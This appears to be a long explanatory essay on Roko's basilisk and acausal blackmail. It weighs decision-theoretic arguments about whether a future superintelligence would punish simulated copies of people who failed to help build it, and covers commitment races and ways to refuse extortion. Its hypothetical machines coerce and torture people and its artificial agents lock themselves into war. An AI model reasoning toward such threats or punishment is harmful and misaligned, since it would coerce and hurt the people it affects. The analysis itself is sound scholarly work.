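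### Why punishment looks like pure cost

Suppose one person's help is worth B to the machine, and let c be its average loss from a policy of actually punishing people like her if they don't help, counting the cases where it doesn't have to punish. Under CDT, the machine can't affect whether she helped, so it gains nothing from the policy and loses c.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also gives the machine no reason to punish, because the machine already knows that it exists and can probably find out who helped. The machine has a reason to punish only if it should choose a general policy and set aside what it has learned.

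A machine could have ordinary reasons to punish its opponents. If it still had enemies, for example, it might harm some of them to frighten the others. But those punishments would work by influencing people who could still act, so the machine would have no such reason to punish somebody for failing to donate decades earlier.

Yudkowsky began his 2014 reply with this causal objection, which he called the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but he conceded that it doesn't settle the matter. Many philosophers deny that rational players must always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and he had proposed his own theory under which they can cooperate. He said that anyone who rejects the causal argument for defecting has implicitly rejected the same argument against the basilisk.

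### The machine would rather bluff

Yudkowsky also objected that the machine wants people to help and gains nothing from the punishment itself. Its best outcome is for people to help because they believe it will punish those who don't, and for it then to punish nobody. He compared this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player convinces the other that she will cooperate and then defects.

Let D be how much likelier a person is to help if the machine would really punish her than if it would only let her think so. Really punishing is better for the machine than bluffing only if

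D × B > c.

Suppose the machine gains 1,000 from her help and loses 1 by having a policy of punishing. Then D must be greater than 0.001. The table shows both a machine that would punish and one that would bluff, for four people who differ in how well they can tell the two apart.

| How well she can tell them apart | Chance she helps a punisher | Chance she helps a bluffer | D | Punisher's average | Bluffer's average |
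|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 20% | 0 | 199 | 200 |
| Barely | 20.02% | 19.98% | 0.0004 | 199.2 | 199.8 |
| Slightly | 20.5% | 19.5% | 0.01 | 204 | 195 |
| Perfectly | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 199 | 0 |

In the first row, the person may be very frightened, and her fear is worth 200 to the machine. But she would be just as frightened of a bluffer, so the machine gets the same benefit either way and does better by not punishing her. It has a reason to carry out the threat only if her fear depends on whether the threat is real.

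Alice is in the last row because she has read Bob's code and can see whether he would punish her. The argument seems to work in her case because she has this knowledge, which real people lack. Yudkowsky said that, as he understood it, nobody on Earth knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

It is hard to see why anyone would study the machine closely enough to detect a bluff, since doing so would only give it a reason to carry out its threat. Two players who want to cooperate, by contrast, both gain from understanding each other better, so they have reason to publish their code or study each other's. Yudkowsky made this point about threats in an angry 2010 comment that told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats.

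The same condition applies to a promised reward. If people can't tell a machine that would reward its helpers from one that would not, the machine does better to keep its resources. With a reward, though, people who want it have a reason to learn more.

Yudkowsky also said there were other obstacles, which he wouldn't describe in case someone found a way around them. Nobody can assess arguments he hasn't published, so they add little to the case against the basilisk.

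### When the benefit is enormous

A defender can reply that B might be vast. If a machine could use the resources of a whole galaxy, help in coming to exist might be worth 10²⁴ times what it would lose by punishing one person. D would then only have to exceed one in 10²⁴, and it seems rash to claim that anyone's choice is that insensitive to the truth.

A participant in a recent discussion on the forum recalled someone putting this objection to Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, by asking whether a machine could really push the relevant probability below about one in 10²⁴. Soares reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." The participant explained this answer by saying that a superintelligent machine would know that the person had no way of telling whether it would follow through.

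This is a second-hand report of an assertion, with no calculation. There are better reasons to doubt that a large B makes the argument work. If nothing the person knows distinguishes a punisher from a bluffer, D is exactly zero, and multiplying it by a larger B still gives zero. If she can tell them apart even slightly, D could be negative, because someone who became surer that a machine would torture people might work harder to stop anyone from building it, as Gerard and Roko both expected.

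B is also the value of one person's help, which may be far less than the value of the machine's existence. Suppose existing is worth 10¹² to the machine, and her donation raises the probability that it exists by one in a billion. Her help is then worth 1,000, as in the table. If the machine would certainly have existed anyway and she could only have made it exist slightly sooner, her help is worth even less.

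The reply about vast stakes therefore needs a positive estimate of D based on some evidence. Evidential cooperation in large worlds has a similar weakness, since it relies on a tiny dependence that nobody can measure, but its defenders can at least argue that similar reasoning tends to produce similar choices. We have no comparable reason to think that frightened people can tell real threats from empty ones when the machine making them doesn't exist yet.

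### Rival machines and Pascal's mugging

The machine's demand has been clear so far, but people might build many different machines, and these could demand different things. One might punish people who failed to help create it, while its rival punished those who did help. A third might punish anyone who gave in to such threats, to discourage others from doing so. Helping one machine to exist could also make another less likely to exist.

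Let L be the harm that a punishment would do to a person, and k what it would cost her to comply. Let x be the probability that complying would save her from punishment, and y the probability that complying would bring punishment on her. She has reason to comply only if

(x − y) × L > k.

With L = 1,000,000 and k = 100, x must exceed y by at least 1 in 10,000. If she can't tell which is greater, she has no reason to comply, however bad the punishment would be. The machines then have less reason to threaten her, because she doesn't know what they want from her.

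Defenders answer that the two probabilities needn't be equal. Existing would help nearly any machine achieve its goal, and far more people have heard of Roko's version than of its opposites, which makes it a natural Schelling point. Critics reply that the version's fame today will have very little influence on which machines people build. It is also unclear which actions would help a given machine, since a donation to safety research, for instance, might hasten one machine and prevent another.

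These arguments resemble the debate over Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. A standard objection is that a different god might punish that belief. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form outside any recognised religion.

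A closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously tomorrow. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. Eventually he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet because, by his reasoning, even a minute chance of that reward is worth it.

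In the basilisk argument, L plays the same role as the mugger's promise. However small a probability a person assigns to the threat, somebody can describe a punishment terrible enough to outweigh it. Proposed responses include putting an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, and treating a claim as less probable the more extreme it is. One could also point out that a mugger with magical powers might use them to harm whoever pays him.

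People who take the basilisk seriously object that it is far more probable than the mugger's magic, since many people do expect superintelligent machines. That is a fair point about whether such machines will exist, but what matters is the much smaller probability that a machine would exist, want her in particular to have helped, and use resources to punish her. The argument about bluffing gives a specific reason to think the punishment unlikely. A worse punishment may also take more of the machine's resources, in which case D would have to be larger for the machine to gain by carrying it out.

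### Threats against copies

A machine that appears a century from now could not directly punish most people alive today. The usual answer is that it would simulate them and punish the copies. This could worry someone because she cares what happens to her copies, or because she thinks she might already be one of them.

The second worry has a respectable philosophical source, Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In it, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, telling him that the Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as he is, including reading this message, and will be tortured if it doesn't surrender within ten minutes.

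Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Let s be the probability that he is the duplicate, T how bad the torture would be, and V how much he values carrying out his plan. His expected loss is s × T if he refuses to surrender and (1 − s) × V if he surrenders. When s is one half, he should surrender if T is greater than V, and Elga concludes that he should surrender.

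To support the equal division, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable memories and experiences. When Al wakes, he reasons as follows.

1. The toss had no effect on the duplication, so the probability of heads is still 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, that would tell him nothing about the coin, so the probability of heads would still be 10%. "Al after tails" is therefore nine times as probable as "Al after heads".
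3. Suppose the researchers had let only Al wake up after heads, and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever woke would know that he was one of those two, but he would have learned nothing about the coin. "The duplicate after tails" is therefore also nine times as probable as "Al after heads".

The two possibilities with tails must then have a probability of 45% each. "Al after heads" has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for "the duplicate after heads". Altogether, there is a 50% chance that he is Al.

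Step 3 is the controversial one. An objector might say that whoever wakes remembers being Al and should trust his memory, which would make heads very likely. Elga replies that the person who wakes shouldn't trust it, because he knows that somebody with that memory would wake up however the coin landed.

Other philosophers and physicists reject the principle behind the argument. Weatherson argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, where the odds are known, and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that Elga's reasoning is circular, because it includes a step that is justified only if one already accepts the principle.

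Even if Elga is right, his argument gives the basilisk little support. His principle covers only duplicates that a person believes exist in her own world. He calls it absurd for her to give equal weight to every imaginable predicament that would feel like hers, such as being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. Dr. Evil learns that his duplicate exists from a message whose source is completely reliable, but nobody has received such a message from a future machine.

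The story also assumes that the Philosophy Defense Force isn't bluffing. After ten minutes, it would gain nothing by torturing a duplicate that hadn't surrendered. Dr. Evil expects it to do so only because he knows its messages are always true. The threat also reaches him before he decides, so it can influence him by ordinary causation.

Elga himself was uneasy that the principle could make the Earth's fate depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 999 of them, he would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the duplicate and a 999 in 1,001 chance of being a brain that would be tortured for surrendering. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. This is the problem of rival punishers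 again, with the number of copies determining which threat counts for more.

### An argument without any blackmail

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another post on the forum, presents a version of the argument that is meant to work without a deal between the person and the machine. The reader has to decide whether to do all she can to create an observer who faces this same question and will suffer if it answers no. If she answers no, she may suffer, because she might herself be such an observer, created by someone who answered yes.

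The post then argues that this is more likely than it sounds. Suppose that in the world as it appears, one person in 10,000 ever thinks about this question. In a world where people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations, nearly every observer thinks about it. Her thinking about it would then favour the second world by 10,000 to 1.

She has to combine that ratio with how probable she thought the second world was to begin with. If she started by giving it one chance in a billion, she should now give it about one in 100,000. The two hypotheses also describe different possible worlds, so Elga's principle does not tell her to treat them as equally likely. The same method would also favour any hypothesis on which most observers think exactly what she is thinking, as the post acknowledges. In a later comment, its author adds that the argument may fail altogether on another way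 of reasoning about observers. In both worlds exactly one observer is her, so finding that she exists may be no evidence for either.

Other users said that punishing her would not benefit the later agent. The author answered that the later agent might also fear that it was a simulation and would be punished for failing to punish her. But then each punisher must fear another one above it. One reply observed that this chain could continue until the heat death of the universe, which leaves the original threat without support.

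Another suggestion was that people threaten the machine in return by committing to build thousands of other machines that would simulate it and punish it if it tortured anyone. The author pointed out that these people would then be creating minds in order to punish them, which is what they had condemned.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026 a LessWrong poster asked for one reasonably clear reason why such threats can't work on people, and later argued that none of the usual reasons was conclusive. The poster imagined any superintelligent machine that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, rather than one built to follow CEV.

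The most interesting part of the defence is the poster's reply to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't model the machine in enough detail. The poster argued that people need to model only the part that decides whether to punish, and that the argument for punishing is short enough for a person to follow. We can't predict a chess program's moves, the poster wrote, but we can predict that it will generally prefer losing a pawn to losing a queen. If the machine and the person both work through the same argument, its conclusion determines both what the machine does and what the person expects.

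The poster thought that EDT might allow the machine to work through the argument and then ignore the result, but that a theory based on logical connections would not. If the machine can rationally ignore the result, the argument was never sound, and the person was wrong to believe it.

This reply only moves the difficulty, because the person still has to know whether the argument is sound for a mind that can think of considerations she can't. She can easily follow both a short argument for punishing and a short argument for bluffing, but she can't tell which one the machine would act on. The chess comparison doesn't help her. People have good evidence about what a queen is worth because they know the rules of chess and have seen many games, but they have no such evidence about what a superintelligent machine would conclude about threats to punish past choices.

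The poster also asked why ignorance should block threats if it doesn't block cooperation. Yudkowsky had apparently suggested that one might cooperate with a machine from another universe that cared only about paperclips. In his 2014 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that cooperation also requires strong knowledge of the other party, but both parties want that knowledge, whereas the target of a threat is better off without it.

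Another participant questioned whether the machine would have reason to punish anyone. Soares and Fallenstein found that a machine that started with CDT and then rewrote itself would still ignore predictions made before the rewrite. Such a machine would have no reason to punish people for what they did before it was built. The poster answered that a machine might adopt something like TDT before it became superintelligent, or come to think about its place in many possible worlds. Either is possible, but a defender of the argument would have to show that it was likely.

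The poster suggested that rival machines might cooperate to make a single demand, that people create some superintelligent machine, whichever one it was. The critics saw no reason for machines with very different goals to form this alliance. Some machines might care about human welfare, and others would gain more from a general rule against extortion. Critch's norms might supply such a rule. The poster feared that it would protect only beings able to reason fluently about acausal trade, much as people exclude animals from their own agreements. Nobody in the exchange could show which beings the norms would cover.

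The participants disagreed widely about the probabilities. The poster thought that responding to the threat would almost certainly change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. One critic put the chance of punishment nearer one in 10 billion. Neither figure came from a measurement, but the critic did explain that punishment would require a machine to have enough information to recreate the person, find it worthwhile to do so, and prefer punishing her to every other use of the resources.

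The poster thought the possible suffering was so extreme that the sceptics had to prove it wouldn't happen. A commenter answered that an outcome should govern what people do only if it is likely enough as well as bad enough. As a better test, the commenter proposed that somebody write a program that reasons its way into giving in to an acausal threat, so that others could check each step. The program games described earlier allow this kind of check, but in those games each program has the other's code.

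Some of the people in these discussions were clearly frightened. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch writes that the way writers have framed the subject, rather than the facts about it, has distressed some readers. The story of Alice and Bob, for example, invites readers to put themselves in Alice's place, although they have never seen Bob's code and have no assurance that he will exist.

### Which objections depend on a decision theory

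Most people's first objection is that the punishment would come too late to benefit the machine. Of the main objections, this is the only one a defender can escape by adopting a different decision theory.

| Objection | Does it depend on a decision theory? | Where it would not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment comes too late to benefit the machine | Yes. It holds under CDT, and under EDT once the machine knows who helped | A machine that follows FDT or UDT and carries out the policy that looked best beforehand |
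| A machine with humane values would not torture people | No | A machine with other goals |
| People can't tell a punisher from a bluffer | No | Someone who can read the machine's code, as Alice can |
| Rival machines may make opposite demands | No | A case where one demand is clearly likelier than the others |
| People have no good evidence that copies of them face punishment | No | Someone who learns of a copy from a reliable source, as Dr. Evil does |

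The theories disagree about what can make D greater than zero, and under CDT D is zero even for Alice. But if a person would act the same way whether the machine was a punisher or a bluffer, D is zero under all the theories, and the machine has no reason to incur c.

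## Whether an agent can refuse threats and still trade

An agent that trades acausally bases its actions on what it expects others to do. This seems to make it vulnerable to threats, which only work on agents that respond to expectations. Yudkowsky denied this in a 2010 comment on Roko's post. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes his claim that there is an obvious equilibrium in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He admitted that a formal proof would have to wait until timeless decision theory (TDT) was worked out in more detail.

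The claim rests on the idea that nobody gains by threatening a person who is sure to ignore the threat. How much this protects her depends on how well the threatener can predict her and what he does with the prediction.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein built Retro Blackmail on a simpler case, Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the agent has no chance to rewrite itself. As before, a researcher who can predict the agent releases a virus only when confident that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. Unless the agent pays, the virus activates by itself within a day of its release and costs the researcher and the agent $150 million each.

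Once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. An agent that follows either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) would therefore pay. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. If the agent's policy were to refuse, the researcher would foresee that and not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

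Soares and Fallenstein assume perfect prediction. Suppose instead that the researcher mispredicts at rate m, whichever policy the agent has. A payer faces the virus with probability 1 − m and loses 100(1 − m) on average, in millions of dollars. A refuser faces it only by mistake and loses 150m. Refusing is the better policy when

150m < 100(1 − m),

which means that m must be below 0.4.

| Researcher's error rate | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
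|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $0 |
| 10% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 40% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |

More generally, if the threatener demands d and threatens a harm of h, refusing is better when the error rate m is below d/(d + h). Small demands are therefore harder to refuse. If a researcher who errs 10% of the time asked for $10 million, a payer would lose $9 million on average, while a refuser would still lose $15 million. The reasoning that favours refusing large demands favours paying this one. An agent that ignored all blackmail would do worse than one that paid small demands, unless paying them attracted enough additional threats to change the result.

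### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, mechanical blackmail, to show how an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) reasons after receiving a threat. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program himself once it starts, so he runs it only if he predicts that she will pay.

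Suppose the victim learns from a letter that the program is running. Under CDT and EDT she pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under FDT she refuses, reasoning as she would in front of the transparent boxes. If her decision procedure led her to pay when she received a blackmail letter, the blackmailer would almost certainly have foreseen it and run the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, he would almost certainly have foreseen that and left her alone.

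The agent seems to be ignoring the letter she is holding. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter does affect her reasoning, because it tells her which situation she is choosing a response to. But they think she should allow for the possibility that she would have observed something different if she acted differently.

They also consider a blackmailer who always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The victim should refuse even if she has the letter and knows that he misjudged her, although this will cost her $1,000,000. If he mistakenly threatened more than 0.1% of refusers, FDT would tell her to pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which seems to be a misprint.)

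In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who is certain that she will never face a similar threat again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He answers that she has already received a threat, so she can no longer choose to avoid it.

Schwarz's example needs an extremely reliable blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT tells the victim to refuse the $1 demand only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Refusing looks most absurd when refusers are least likely to be threatened. That is a good reason to adopt a policy of refusing in advance, but it won't persuade Schwarz, who is asking what the victim should do once she has been threatened anyway.

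He also objects to how FDT measures the value of refusing. The value of an act ordinarily depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, but in nearly all the situations that FDT counts in favour of refusing, the victim receives no letter and so doesn't refuse anything.

Schwarz's suggestion of changing what a causal agent cares about, for example by giving it some pride or a desire for revenge, would work here too. If the victim of the virus valued defying the researcher at more than $50 million, it would refuse after the release under CDT, and a researcher who knew this would not target it.

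### Threats made regardless of the prediction

A policy of refusing threats protects the agent only if the threatener's behavior depends on that policy. The table compares the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail with one who releases the virus whatever the agent's policy is. Predictions are perfect. Each pair gives the agent's result first and the researcher's second, in millions of dollars.

| | Researcher releases only if the agent would pay | Researcher releases regardless |
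|---|---|---|
| **Agent's policy is to pay** | (−100, 100) | (−100, 100) |
| **Agent's policy is to refuse** | (0, 0) | (−150, −150) |

Yudkowsky's equilibrium is in the bottom left. The agent would lose $100 million by switching to a policy of paying, and the researcher would lose $150 million by releasing the virus regardless. But the top right is an equilibrium too. If the researcher will release the virus anyway, refusing costs the agent another $50 million, and the researcher can't get more than $100 million by becoming selective. So refusing threats can be part of an equilibrium, but this doesn't tell us which equilibrium the two will reach.

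Releasing the virus regardless can be profitable. The researcher gains $100 million from each agent who pays and loses $150 million on each who refuses, so threatening agents indiscriminately would make money if more than 60% of them paid. A lone refuser among many payers could therefore suffer from a threat that was worth making only because the others would pay.

A defender of refusing can say that this threat still depends on a prediction, though one about agents in general. If all of them refused, the researcher would stop. This gives an agent a reason to refuse if its choice is correlated with many others' choices, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. If its choice reveals nothing about the others', the agent would lose $150 million instead of $100 million by refusing, without deterring anyone.

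In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also proposed that a superintelligent machine with good goals could cancel out whatever anyone had done in response to real blackmail, so that threateners would gain nothing even from people who gave in. The machine would need enough power and information to undo what those people had done.

### Commitment races

Each side in the table does best if only the other side adjusts. The researcher wants to release the virus regardless of the agent's policy and have the agent adjust, while the agent wants to refuse regardless of what the researcher does. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this gives both a reason to commit as early as possible.

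The argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they choose only by expected consequences. They therefore don't care whether somebody's bad behaviour produced the options they now face. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins against a coward, but if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

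Who moves first in such a race depends on whether an agent learns of another's commitment before making her own, and has little to do with which commitment comes earlier in time. If civilisation A works out what B will insist on and then adapts its policy, A has moved second, even if B won't exist for another billion years.

In Kokotajlo's view, adopting updateless decision theory (UDT) is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has to decide how long to think before adopting it. Thinking longer would improve the agent's policy, but it might also reveal what others have already committed to, which would give the agent a reason to yield. Acausal bargaining makes this worse, because the others predict the agent's reasoning and it can't bluff them.

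Agents risk committing themselves before they know enough. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial agents that each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob disagreed over the same two solutions, but neither punished the other, so both still did much better than they would have without a deal. Here the commitment to punish causes the harm, which could be enormous even if the two ideas of fairness are nearly the same.

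Kokotajlo argues that foreseeing the disaster may not prevent it, because each agent benefits individually from committing first, even though they would benefit collectively from learning more beforehand. He accepts that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but artificial agents might be able to make commitments that people can't, by changing their code, and might care less about their reputations. He is unsure how serious the problem will be. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and says he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

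Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only when somebody responds foolishly to an agent that appears committed. He had invented TDT because he doubted that two highly rational agents could do no better than defect against each other, and he thought people should likewise doubt that the first agent to commit must take nearly everything. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably avoid these races, but he wasn't confident that the agents people build will be that rational. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky then conceded that he had described what a solution should look like but had not derived one from first principles.

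### Deciding what to respond to

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that an agent faces a trade-off in deciding whether to let its later acts depend on something it may learn. If it does, it can respond well to what it finds, but others may exploit this, as the researcher exploits an agent that pays on seeing the virus. No single rule is best for every agent, because the best choice depends on which other agents each one expects to meet. Agents who start from different beliefs may therefore choose policies that conflict.

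A reader illustrated the problem with the game of Chicken, where a player can be aggressive ("Hawk") or yield ("Dove"). If my opponent would yield to a machine that always plays Hawk, I should turn myself into such a machine. But if my opponents expect me to yield to one, they will turn themselves into machines too, so I shouldn't be someone who yields. If I don't yield, I am already behaving like the machine, and two players who both behave that way will crash.

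Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to fear information. It can learn anything, as long as it then reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that his descriptions of agents who were scared to learn had been caricatures. The agent still has to decide beforehand how it will react, using whatever beliefs it has at the time.

Another reader suggested a compromise in which an agent ignores its observations when choosing a policy but makes full use of anything it works out by reasoning, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that the line between observing and reasoning may not be sharp, and that other agents may still try to exploit those who respond to what they work out. Everyone would be safer if nobody tried this, but each agent needs some assurance about the others. He still thought most deliberation was very likely safe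 in practice.

Superintelligent agents might not find a way to coordinate. Greater intelligence would help them find reliable agreements, but it would also help each of them find ways to get a little more than the others, and we don't know which effect would be larger. Soto compares assuming that they would coordinate to assuming that a better Go player will win. Making a Go program stronger makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

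### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky's policy also requires the agent to recognise which proposals are blackmail. *Extortion and trade negotiations* points out that ordinary bargaining is full of threats, since each side implies that it will walk away if it doesn't get its terms. Extortion differs because the extortioner threatens to leave the victim worse off than she would be by default. The victim would prefer that the extortioner couldn't make credible threats, whereas a customer is glad that a shop can offer to sell her things.

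A barista who charges $3.95 for a coffee will withhold it from anyone who doesn't pay. A customer who refuses leaves no worse off than when he came in, so the barista is making an offer rather than a threat. An agent that refused every demand of the form "pay or go without" would never buy anything.

Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $100 if they agree on how, and otherwise get nothing. Bob demands $80, although an even split seems fair. If the default is no deal, Alice loses nothing by refusing, and the demand is just a hard bargain. If the default is the $50 she would get from a fair partner, Bob is threatening to make her worse off. A policy of refusing threats therefore covers this demand only if it includes a view about what is fair. A demand for a fair share can also be extortion, if it is backed by a threat of violence.

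The law has a similar problem, because courts sometimes condemn a threat to do something lawful and sometimes don't. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that such a threat is coercive only if the person making it would not have carried out the threatened act if he couldn't make threats. By this test, the barista's threat isn't coercive, since she wouldn't give away coffee even if she had no way to charge for it. The researcher's threat is coercive, because without the hope of payment he or she would have no reason to release a virus at a cost of $150 million.

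This test is hard to apply in an acausal trade. Suppose civilisation B looks after animals exactly when it predicts that civilisation A will make paperclips. As before, A gains 10 if B looks after the animals and loses 2 by making the paperclips. B might have no interest in animals and be offering to help them, or it might be threatening to withdraw care that it would otherwise have given for its own reasons. The table gives A's result in each case.

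| What B would do if it could ask for nothing | A makes paperclips | A refuses, and B does what it would have done anyway | A refuses, and B keeps to its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the animals alone** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Look after the animals** | 8 | 10 | 0 |

B follows the same rule in both rows, so its conduct depends on A's in the same way. A loses a trade worth 8 if it mistakes the offer for a threat, and gives up 2 unnecessarily if it mistakes the threat for an offer. To tell them apart, A must know what B would have done if B had been unable to ask for anything. Predicting B's actual rule is already difficult, and A can never observe what B would have done in that other case.

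The last column adds threats that don't depend on what B predicts A will do. Even if A correctly identifies a threat, refusing it is a mistake if B will follow its rule anyway.

Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" approaches the distinction between threats and trade from the threatener's side. Under his test, an agent carries out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan, so it would not carry out a threat that had failed. If everyone followed this test and knew that the others did, no threat would be credible. Nobody would then need a policy of refusing threats, and trade could continue. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted.

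Gauthier's test is less useful when some threateners don't follow it, or when they arrange for the harm to happen automatically. The researcher's virus activates by itself, so the researcher has no later decision to which the test could apply. The test also doesn't justify refusing after the researcher has misjudged the victim. A victim that refuses loses $150 million, when it would have lost at most $100 million without a policy of refusing, so by Gauthier's standard it should pay.

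The demand for $80 is a harder case for the test. If the woman turns down the remaining $20 on principle, the man gets nothing and is worse off than if he had never insisted on $80. But she is also worse off than she would be without that principle. Under the test, both of them should give way, but it doesn't determine who should do so first.

### Refusing unfair terms some of the time

Yudkowsky would respond to hard bargaining by accepting unfair terms just rarely enough that demanding them is unprofitable. If somebody demands $6 out of $10 and he thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. If they were splitting $100 and the fair share was $50, he would accept a demand for x dollars, where x is more than 50, with a probability slightly below 50/x.

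| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| $60 | Just under 83.3% | Just under $50 | About $33.30 |
| $80 | Just under 62.5% | Just under $50 | About $12.50 |
| $90 | Just under 55.6% | Just under $50 | About $5.60 |

An early commitment to demand $80 doesn't help against this policy, because the responder's chance of refusing doesn't depend on who committed first. The policy also reduces the loss from disagreements about fairness. If one person sincerely thinks his fair share is $55 and the responder thinks it is $50, she accepts his demand about 91% of the time, so they lose roughly 9% of the possible gains. The two agents in Kokotajlo's example, by contrast, go to war over a similar difference.

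But the responder still needs to know what is fair. Suppose the coffee costs the barista $1 to make and is worth $5 to the customer. A price of $3 would split the gain evenly. At $3.95 the barista gains $2.95 instead of $2, so a customer who insisted on an even split would buy the coffee a little less than 68% of the time. People don't shop this way, partly because few of them think a fair price must divide the gain equally.

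The policy also earns less against people who don't respond to it. If someone will demand $80 whatever happens, the responder averages $12.50 by sometimes refusing but would get $20 by always accepting. A critic of Yudkowsky's answer pointed out that the demander may also have decided that compromising would weaken his position, and he may call his demand fair. Kokotajlo replied that nobody profits from threatening an agent who never gives in to threats, though others may still harm it.

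### Making the fight less costly

Agents who can't be sure of avoiding a clash may be able to make one less destructive. One proposal is a compulsory waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, during which each party can withdraw its commitment in response to the others'. This could prevent some accidental clashes between parties who can communicate and enforce the delay, but acausal traders can do neither.

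Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, for people who leave their bargaining to representatives. It is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have bargained under the original instructions. The people making the change don't need to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair.

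In the virus case, the agent might arrange to treat the deletion of some worthless file exactly as it now treats a loss of $150 million. The researcher could then threaten to delete the file instead of threatening to release the virus. The agent would pay in the same circumstances as before, so the researcher would lose no bargaining power. If the agent refused, the researcher would delete the file, and neither would lose $150 million.

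This works only if the agent bargains over the file as it would have bargained over the virus. If it secretly cared less about the file, it would refuse more often, and the researcher would have reason to go back to the virus. The researcher must also notice the change and believe it, which would be difficult without contact. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced agents, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

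One participant in the debate over commitment races favours adopting such safeguards early and leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable agents later. The safeguard reduces the damage when bargaining fails but does not change the terms of successful bargains. An agent that would have paid the researcher $100 million to stop the virus would still pay the same amount to save the file.
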